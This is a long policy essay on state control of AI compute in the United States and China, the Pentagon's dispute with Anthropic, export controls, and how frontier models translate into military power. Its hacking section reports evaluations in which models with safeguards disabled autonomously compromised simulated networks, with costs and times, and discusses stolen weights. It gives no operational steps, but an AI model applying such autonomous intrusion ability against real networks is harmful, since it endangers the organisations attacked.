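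The threat of an order could be enough to secure that agreement. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who observes that officials can sometimes get what they want through consultation because they have the power to order it. But directors of a public company who gave away data centres for a token payment would risk shareholder lawsuits, so they would be safer obeying a formal order than volunteering.

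At a fair price, the plan would cost up to $300 billion a year, about ten times the Pentagon's DPA request for 2027. Thirty per cent of the compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025 is about 6 million H100-equivalents. The estimate uses the rate in Anthropic's rental deal with xAI, which works out at no more than $50,000 a year for each H100-equivalent.

Courts might also act too slowly to undo an unlawful seizure. A judge can suspend a DPA order within days, but in 1952 the government held the steel mills for 55 days before the Supreme Court ruled. At the speed *AI 2027* describes for August 2027, OpenBrain would make nearly two years of ordinary progress in that time, and returning its competitors' chips would not restore the lead they had lost.

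### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to drop these limits. He threatened to invoke the DPA if the company refused, as Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) reported. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

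The strength of the threat depended on what the Pentagon would have demanded. If the Pentagon wanted the existing Claude without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was ordering the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that Claude without those limits is a product it doesn't sell to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government in this case.

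The Pentagon's case would have been weaker if it had demanded a version of Claude retrained without built-in safeguards, because a retrained model looks like a new product. That demand would also have raised the unsettled question of whether training a model is a form of free speech. An order for data-centre capacity would raise neither problem, so the dispute is a poor guide to how a court would treat pooled compute.

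The Pentagon did not follow through on the DPA threat. Hegseth instead formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). As Rozenshtein notes, treating Claude as too dangerous for the military to use is hard to reconcile with the earlier threat, which implied that the military could not do without it.

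Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" for the company's criticism and that Claude posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different legal power.

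The appeals court majority in Washington thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing military work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, a company that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product is not the kind of supply-chain risk the law covers (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The California ruling remained in effect, but the Pentagon could keep removing Claude and banning it from defence work. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

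The Washington ruling gives the Pentagon wide freedom to choose what it buys, but it does not help the government take a company's property, because courts have long treated buying and taking as separate matters.

### Export licences, shares and the November elections

In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models. The reason was apparently concern about the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or compensation.

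The government used one directive to make Anthropic withdraw its best products worldwide, without taking any property. The effect on sales was probably brief, since Claude Fable 5 was on public sale by 1 July. The directive had little to do with pooling compute, because Anthropic kept its chips.

Also in June, officials held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about public shareholdings or profit-sharing. Trump said he would invite 12 to 15 AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of the company. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes the main news reports on these plans and calls the offer an attempt to appease Trump. There is no public sign that the government has received the shares.

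The administration has used the DPA itself mainly to increase supply. In April Trump issued determinations covering the electricity grid and large-scale energy infrastructure (Sofi, *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*, 2026). In October he used the act again to raise petrol and diesel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, 2026). These measures rely on Title III, which offers companies money without forcing them to act.

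The government has taken land to help companies build compute, but it has not taken compute from them. Collins (2026), in *70% of Americans don’t want data centers built nearby*, reported in July that landowners were being forced to sell property for infrastructure that data centres need.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*). The AI policy publication Transformer judged that strong legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*).

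The elections left the president's existing powers unchanged. Their clearest effect on compute may come through the renewal of the DPA. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on 30 November that Congress would probably pass another stopgap budget, lasting until February or March. If Congress extends the DPA to the same date, the new Congress will decide on the next renewal and could limit the act's use against AI companies. The House bill with the emergency condition would have to start again, because unfinished bills die when a Congress ends.

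### The argument over public ownership

People who want more public control over AI companies have very different aims. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not be left to a few oligarchs. Both aim to share the wealth or take power from the companies' owners, not to get ahead of China.

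Security hawks care more about who directs the research and who can steal it than about who owns the companies. *America's Superintelligence Project*, for example, calls for a single, heavily guarded national effort. Such a project would need control over staff, weights and data centres, but not ownership of the companies. The railway takeover shows that the government can run an industry's equipment without buying it.

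A large enough shareholding could serve both groups. Five per cent of OpenAI would give the government a share of the profits and little else. With half the shares in each leading company, the government could press them to share compute and research, or to merge. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion and Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion, buying half of each would have cost $616 billion in total.

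All of these plans have opponents. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects both "hard" nationalisation, or outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as shareholdings and profit-sharing. It argues that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support, and that competition would suffer. It prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

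In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) makes the related complaint that presidents of both parties have stretched the DPA, a wartime law, into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Rozenshtein accepts more government involvement than either critic, but wants Congress to write the rules for military AI so that the Pentagon does not have to improvise with a law designed for steel mills and tank factories.

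R Street's objection is strongest against a government that picks technical approaches, and weaker against a small shareholding with no say in research. Its alternatives, taxes and general regulation, would not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model, which is the hawks' main worry. Stricter security rules for all the leading companies might do more to prevent theft, and the government could impose many of them through its contracts without owning or seizing anything.

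## How far the Chinese state directs compute

As far as the public record shows, neither the Chinese nor the US government had seized compute by early December 2026, though the Chinese government would face much less legal resistance if it did. The Chinese state builds data centres, pushes companies towards Chinese chips and has begun to control which AI technology may leave the country. Chinese developers still compete with one another for chips, staff and customers.

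### What Beijing can order

China's closest equivalent to the DPA is the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010. Once the leadership declares a mobilisation, governments can requisition equipment, buildings and sites that companies own or use. Data centres easily fit that description. Governments must return the property afterwards and compensate the owner for direct losses. The US Supreme Court ruled against the government's seizure of steel mills in 1952, but Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and would be unlikely to rule against its leaders in an emergency. There is no public sign that anyone has applied the law to AI.

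In ordinary times, officials rely on influence inside companies. Chinese law requires companies, including private ones, to let party organisations operate within them. State bodies also hold "golden shares", small stakes with special rights, in several internet companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. That is more say than the American government would get from 5% of OpenAI. But Beijing has used golden shares mainly to supervise what internet companies publish, and there is little evidence that it uses them to direct chips.

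The state also invests in AI companies, but it does not put all its money into one. In 2025, funds owned by several city governments bought stakes in Z.AI, with each city hoping to attract some of the company's business. The travel restrictions on AI researchers keep valuable people in China but do not control what they work on.

### Data centres and the plan for a national network

*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes a system in which the state plans energy, land, hardware and training, then invites companies to compete. It cites an official slogan for this division of labour, that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. Provinces and cities also compete for talent and high-tech investment.

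The main programme already in force, "East Data, West Computing", began in 2022. It places clusters of data centres in regions such as Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity are cheaper than on the crowded east coast. The state plans servers and power plants together as infrastructure, so new wind, solar and nuclear capacity goes up alongside the data centres. Power therefore constrains Chinese AI less than chips do.

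Beijing also sets targets for total computing capacity. In October 2023 six government agencies adopted a goal of 300 exaflops by 2025, with 35% of it for AI. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second. The industry ministry later reported 788 exaflops of AI compute alone by mid-2025. But it had switched from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, which makes the same chips look faster, so the two figures don't show how far China beat its target. At 16-bit precision an H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the reported capacity equals roughly 800,000 H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had more, about 2 million H100-equivalents, by the end of 2025.

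A national total of computing capacity does not measure whether the chips can be used together. Local governments can meet a target by building many small clusters far from any customer, and *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80% of newly built computing resources stood idle. A single state project would first have to make such scattered chips usable together.

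*China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a much larger plan that was in draft in June 2026, relaying a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The government's main planning agency reportedly wants to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years. The plan would connect China's scattered data centres into one network by 2028. Two state-owned telecoms companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, would run most of it, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including the AI chips.

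That is an average of $59 billion a year. By Chan's figures, the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, eleven times as much. Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year. The state network would be large by Chinese standards but still leave China far behind the United States in spending.

The network would also be different from a single AI project. Connecting data centres lets a customer in Shanghai rent idle chips in Gansu, but it does not determine which customer gets them. Distance would still make the whole network hard to use for one training run. Who runs the network is the part of the plan that matters most for a future seizure, because Beijing could redirect computing time at two state companies without requisitioning anything.

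Developers are also building their own clusters. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre under construction in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg reporting. The company had not deployed the chips as of September, and the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. Each chip is about half as fast as an H100 by Huawei's specifications, so the cluster would equal about 80,000 H100s, or 4% of the compute China had at the end of 2025.

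DeepSeek intends to use the Huawei chips to run models for users and has no plans to train models on them. That fits the view that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips for training. But the Huawei cluster could help DeepSeek's research by freeing Nvidia chips that now serve customers.

### Who gets the chips

Beijing intervenes more actively in chips than in AI research. Yu lists purchasing mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance that steer state-linked data centres away from Nvidia. In November 2025 Reuters reported a stricter, unpublished rule that required new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and those less than 30% complete to remove any foreign ones.

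These policies and the American export controls have changed the market quickly. Nvidia had at least 90% of Chinese AI chip sales before 2023. Chinese suppliers had 41% in 2025, about half of it Huawei's. The draft network's 80% requirement would be about twice the Chinese suppliers' share of the whole market that year.

China may produce fewer AI chips than the *AI 2027* scenario assumes. Huawei expected to make 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, planned 500,000 of its own. At half the speed of an H100 each, Huawei's 750,000 would add about 375,000 H100-equivalents. *AI 2027* has Huawei chips adding 800,000 H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026. The comparison is loose because the periods differ and Huawei sells other chips.

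Chan identifies manufacturing as the main bottleneck. The United States and its allies keep the most advanced chipmaking machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. Chinese factories therefore have to expose each layer of a chip several times on older machines, which raises costs and spoils more chips. The factories aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

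Chips are scarce in China, which gives officials a reason to ration them. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the government had begun intervening in how SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, distributed its output, giving priority to Huawei. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing had approved imports of several hundred thousand Nvidia H200 chips, mainly for three large internet companies, while other companies waited. If both reports are right, Beijing already influences which companies can expand. But it reportedly divided the imported chips among competitors, whereas the Chinese leadership in *AI 2027* sends chips to one place.

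The government's preference for Chinese chips also has a drawback. Requiring developers to use them makes research slower and more difficult now, in return for supplies that Washington cannot cut off later. A state that wanted the best possible model next year would let its developers use whatever chips work best.

### Keeping technology in the country

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026) reproduces the official notice. The public could comment until 15 November, and final rules were to follow. One part took effect at once, requiring companies to register the recipient, country, intended use and expected price before exporting a listed technology. This requirement covers sales, licences and any change that would give a foreign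 owner control of the technology.

The draft distinguishes between moving a model abroad and letting foreigners use it. A Chinese company could still sell answers from its best model over the internet, because the model would stay on the company's servers, but it would need a licence to install a restricted model in a foreign customer's data centre. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) quotes a ministry spokesman as saying that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

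Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft restricts models with more than 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that include the weights. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, also mentions training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and capabilities among the world's ten best. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than that, so a Chinese model could match them without reaching the compute threshold.

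China's draft export controls would ban some exports outright, including models trained on the country's most sensitive national data and agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would also ban exports of AI for generating malicious code, but would only restrict AI that helps find software flaws, which attackers can also use.

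The rules are lenient towards open-weight models. They would not cover technology that is already public, and developers would automatically receive a licence to publish new weights. According to 玉渊谭天, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing. The rules are milder than the limits officials discussed with companies in July, which could have restricted foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that the exemption for online services could let Chinese developers keep expanding abroad.

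For now, the controls do little to stop a rival from obtaining Chinese weights, but they give Beijing advance notice of releases and a procedure it could tighten later. If Beijing stopped granting licences automatically, it could end the flow of Chinese open-weight models without a new law.

In November, by contrast, the US government formally removed an export classification for AI model weights. The classification was part of a January 2025 Biden administration rule that the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce.

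### American limits on chips and rented compute

American export controls determine much of the compute Beijing can distribute. The United States still restricts sales of its best AI chips to China. In January 2026 it began considering licences for the H200, an older Nvidia chip, case by case. This gave Chinese companies a legal source of much better hardware than they could buy at home. Washington has to license each sale, and Beijing can refuse the import. Smugglers also supply chips.

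Renting chips in another country avoids the import problem and most of the risk of smuggling. A Chinese company can send its data to a Malaysian data centre full of Nvidia chips, train a model there and bring back the weights. American controls dealt mainly with where the chips were, so they left this route largely open until November.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then issued a rule to close it. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from evading existing controls through data centres in third countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that BIS filed the rule on 16 November and that it took effect three days later. The rule requires a licence above a threshold, though news reports often describe it as a ban.

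Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies count as Chinese. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. It covers access through intermediaries as well (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*).

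"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the efficiency assumed earlier, those chips could do about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, a quarter of what GPT-4 needed in 2023. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips for experiments or a small service, but not to train a frontier model.

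Companies can partly avoid the rule by splitting work among several sites. The rule adds together data centres that share resources and balance work as a unified whole, but it counts unconnected sites separately. A company could therefore run unrelated experiments at ten sites that are each below the threshold, but a single large training run would need the links that make the sites count as one. The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems under certain conditions, which spares part of the business of companies such as ByteDance.

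Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". Few owners could ignore a threat to their supply of new chips, even though Washington can't switch off a data centre in Malaysia. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those for American-owned users that meet reporting conditions. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects demand for AI compute in South-East Asia to fall.

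China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures over a US rule on data-centre chips (EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026)). The rule is meant to deny Chinese companies foreign compute. It conflicts directly with China's October draft, which gives automatic licences to Chinese companies that need to export technology for their own computing centres abroad. If the US rule works, Chinese developers will depend more on data centres inside China, where the state has far more control over chips, power and permits. The rule could shrink China's total compute and increase Beijing's control over what remains.

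Some shortages of compute are already visible. In November, users reported that DeepSeek had started to cut off long conversations, cap daily use and limit message length for people who did not pay. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes these limits as a way to preserve scarce compute. They began too early for the licence deadline to have caused them. They are also weak evidence that China is unusually short of chips, because any company may ration a free service when demand grows, and the US company Anthropic has had to rent a competitor's data centre. The reported plan to use 160,000 Huawei chips to serve customers is also consistent with growing demand.

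### The scenario's zone and the real industry

| | *AI 2027* around the end of 2026 | China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Over 80% go to one zone at a nuclear plant | Spread over regional hubs, company sites and rented sites abroad |
| Use of existing compute | One collective uses almost half | No known project has a comparable share |
| Research staff | The best are merging into a group led by DeepCent | They work for competing companies |
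| Model weights | Companies share them within the collective | Many companies publish theirs for anyone |
| Contact with the outside | The zone is cut off from foreign networks by February 2027 | Companies sell services and rent compute abroad |
| State control | The leadership directs the whole effort | Officials influence chips, exports and travel; a state-run network is in draft |

Chinese AI companies compete in both models and chips. Start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.AI compete with one another and with Alibaba and ByteDance, which can fund AI from their other businesses. Huawei sells chips to many of these companies while training its own models, and Alibaba designs chips that compete with Huawei's. A merger would require all of them to hand their best people and methods to a competitor, and the local governments that invested in them could also lose out.

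Open publication already gives China some of the benefits of the scenario's collective. Z.AI could adopt DeepSeek's more efficient way of processing long texts because DeepSeek had published it. The companies in *AI 2027* also begin by sharing only ideas. But published ideas help American developers as much as Chinese ones, and publishing them doesn't pool chips.

China's chipmaking programme is its closest real equivalent to the collective. Chan calls it "Manhattan Project-like". Huawei coordinates a network of factories and equipment makers, the state supports the weakest links, and the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls. So the Chinese state can organise a joint effort among companies when it considers the goal important enough. It has chosen to do so for chip supply but, as far as outsiders can tell, not for AI models.

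If the leadership changed its mind, it could move people and software faster than hardware. Officials could order companies to share weights within days, but bringing scattered chips together would take much longer. The draft network would shorten that delay, but not before 2028.

### General AI or AI everywhere

Whether the Chinese government would want to pool compute depends on what it wants AI for. On one reading, it is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) and so has good reason to concentrate its resources. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's senior leadership body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence". A month later, the city of Beijing published measures to promote it. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk openly about reaching AGI, and a 2017 national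 plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

The Chinese phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much more modest goal. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers do not aim for AGI. They see AI as a technology to spread through manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government services, and the national "AI Plus" programme is meant to do this. The programme's 2025 guidelines set adoption targets but no date for AGI. One target is for more than 70% of potential users to be using AI devices and agents by 2027. On this reading, China is competing in cheap models, adoption and robotics rather than racing to AGI, and its factories and engineers matter more in those areas than its stock of chips.

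China's use of compute fits Chan's view better. The draft network would serve many customers, the purchasing rules favour Chinese chips even if research slows, and the export rules make it easy to publish new models. A government preparing a secret push to build AGI would be unlikely to grant automatic licences for giving away the results. Pooling all compute would also mean shutting down the AI services that the "AI Plus" programme is meant to spread.

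But Chan himself attributes China's emphasis on efficiency and adoption partly to its lack of chips and capital, so it may not reflect a lasting preference. A country with 10% of the world's compute has good reason to say that the race is about something other than compute, and China might change its goals if its factories produced enough chips or its spies obtained a much better model. Public documents also reveal little about military and intelligence projects. The proposed ban on exporting agents that serve national defence suggests that officials expect such agents to exist, although it does not show how advanced they are.

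Events abroad could change Chinese aims sooner than new factories could. AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies are already trying to develop their own versions of models like Anthropic's Mythos because of those models' hacking abilities. A government can want hacking ability without believing in AGI, and could set aside compute for it without merging its whole industry. A security project with, say, a tenth of the country's compute would have had about 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is far less than the scenario's collective has, but enough to run a stolen model on a large scale.

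## From better models to military capability

An armed force benefits from a better model only once its people or machines use it. To use the model in a new weapon, the force first has to install it on secure computers, give it military data, connect it to weapons and command systems, test the result, train people and work out how to fight with it. Hacking requires few of these steps. Some of them take longer than the four to nine months that separate the best American and Chinese models.

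### The steps and their delays

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, shows how long secure hosting can take. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon announced that month that it would add xAI's Grok, and OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for the platform in February 2026. Both arrived on 31 August, eight months after the announcement for Grok and nearly seven for ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT went through months of security testing before it was approved (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 had set a target of deploying models within 30 days of their public release. Seven months is about as long as China's lag behind the frontier, though updates from an approved supplier should be quicker.

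A hosted model may also do less than the civilian version. One US official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents or use AI inside an email inbox on GenAI.mil. This is one person's impression, and access evidently varied, because a Pentagon team was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July. Still, a twelvefold difference in output would matter more than a few months' difference between models.

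The next step is to select military data and connect it to the models, because commercial companies do not train them on a force's classified reports or sensor recordings. The best evidence on timing comes from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many requests required a finished project within three to six months of signing. Most budgets were small and none of the requests was for a major weapons system, which suggests that the projects were prototypes. The documents do not show whether any of them worked or entered service.

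Connecting AI to a command system for the first time can take years, but changing the model later is fairly quick. The Pentagon's Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to recognise objects in drone video. It took several years to become the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining sensor data, tracking targets and planning strikes. After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had to replace Claude throughout its classified systems. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September, six months after the removal order, that about 90% of the work was done and that Maven had switched months earlier.

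Testing and training come later still. The Pentagon's rules for AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*), four years after GitHub Copilot, the first popular AI coding assistant, went on general sale. In December, a year after GenAI.mil opened, officials were still preparing "very basic" compulsory AI training (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*).

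Changes to doctrine and organisation have no set end date. Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026, and two months later a memo was still setting deadlines for settling the details (Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In China, the PLA's newspaper has long promised that AI will not replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that this promise will hold. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA wants AI advice partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgement. The PLA may therefore adopt AI quickly, but its officers may be poor at noticing when the advice is wrong.

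| Step | Evidence | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hosting | Grok and ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | 7–8 months for a new supplier |
| Military data and a first prototype | PLA requests, 2023–24 | 3–6 months |
| First integration with command systems | Maven, from 2017 | Several years |
| New model in an integrated system | Replacement of Claude, 2026 | Up to 7 months |
| Basic training | Pentagon course still in preparation | Over a year |
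| Autonomous weapons in quantity | American drone programmes since 2023 | 2 to 6 years |
| Doctrine and organisation | Autonomous Warfare Command | Probably years |

Steps can overlap, so adding up the delays would overstate the total. The figures also come from peacetime, and a war would shorten some of them.

### Hacking comes first

A government that wants to use a model for hacking needs computers, network access and people to choose the targets. Its intelligence agencies often have these already, and can work in secret without waiting for a weapons programme.

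Models improved rapidly at hacking in 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of a task by how long it would take a human expert. In February, AISI estimated that the length of tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could reliably complete tasks of about 16 minutes. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time, and six tasks is a small sample, but neither fact can account for such a large improvement.

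Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It succeeded in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other. AISI had left deliberate weaknesses in these networks, so it spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. This network follows many recommended security practices and has no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of OpenAI's newest models solved it in every completed run.

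| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. At $168 each, a thousand attacks like these would cost $168,000. Skilled human hackers would cost more, and no intelligence agency has enough of them to attack a thousand networks at once.

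The test was easier than a real operation in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a configuration mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards, as anyone who holds the weights can do. The result is therefore a good guide to what a thief could do with the model, though not to what ordinary customers can do.

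A military attacker may also need to reach a network with no internet connection, stay hidden for months, understand unusual control equipment and cause damage at a chosen moment. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, mentions in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that suspected Chinese hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August. The company sells cyber services and gives few details, so this is weak evidence of what such attacks can achieve.

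Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare, in which a company or government with early access can fix its software before everyone else has the same hacking tool. Stealing a model on the day it is finished would deprive defenders of that time.

### Intelligence and planning

Using a model for intelligence analysis requires classified data and secure hosting, but no new weapons. A model can translate intercepted messages, summarise reports, compare satellite images and draft plans for staff to check. Mistakes do less harm here than in a weapon that fires by itself, if someone has time to catch them.

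The United States has publicly gone furthest in adopting AI for military use. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its January 2026 strategy set out seven leading projects, including AI agents for planning campaigns and an effort to turn technical intelligence into new weapons within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used Claude during the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and again during the strikes on Iran that began in February. In Iran, Claude reportedly helped to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, though nobody outside the government can tell how much difference it made.

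Older AI had already brought large gains. In a 2024 CSET study, Probasco described how an American army corps using Maven could select targets with about 20 people, a job that had taken about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps did this mostly with image recognition and well-designed software, before large language models were part of the system. This is some of the best evidence that years of work on data and procedures can matter more than having the newest model.

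Michael drew a different lesson from the break with Anthropic, saying the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model because the leading model changes every month, or even every week. An army that has built its software around one model may be unable to switch when another company pulls ahead.

### Weapons take longest

A better model can write a drone's control software in an afternoon, but it can't test the drone in flight or build the factory. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had reportedly delivered hundreds. The US Air Force chose two companies in April 2024 to build drones that fly alongside fighter jets. The first flew in August 2025, and the Air Force hopes to have them in service by the end of the decade.

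A frontier model is also too big to fit in a drone. Chinese researchers get around this by training small models for a single job. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters investigation of more than 80 papers and patents. It reports that the PLA's National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model until it could run on board a drone, where it could help the drone navigate and choose targets even after losing contact with its operators. China's Academy of Military Sciences did something similar for target recognition at sea, in simulated operations with ships and unmanned submarines. A stolen frontier model would be useful mainly for training such small models, and the PLA would still have to test them on real equipment.

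Weapons research is also limited by the need for physical tests. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to study radar and heat signatures with the help of DeepSeek and Alibaba models, as McFaul and Bresnick reported in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Better simulations could replace some physical tests, but a government will not rely on a missile in a war until it has been flight-tested.

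### What the PLA does with open models

China's armed forces use models that anyone can download. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents in the six months to October 2025 that specified DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick give examples ranging from translation and flight-path analysis to propaganda and the command of groups of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range where DeepSeek would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

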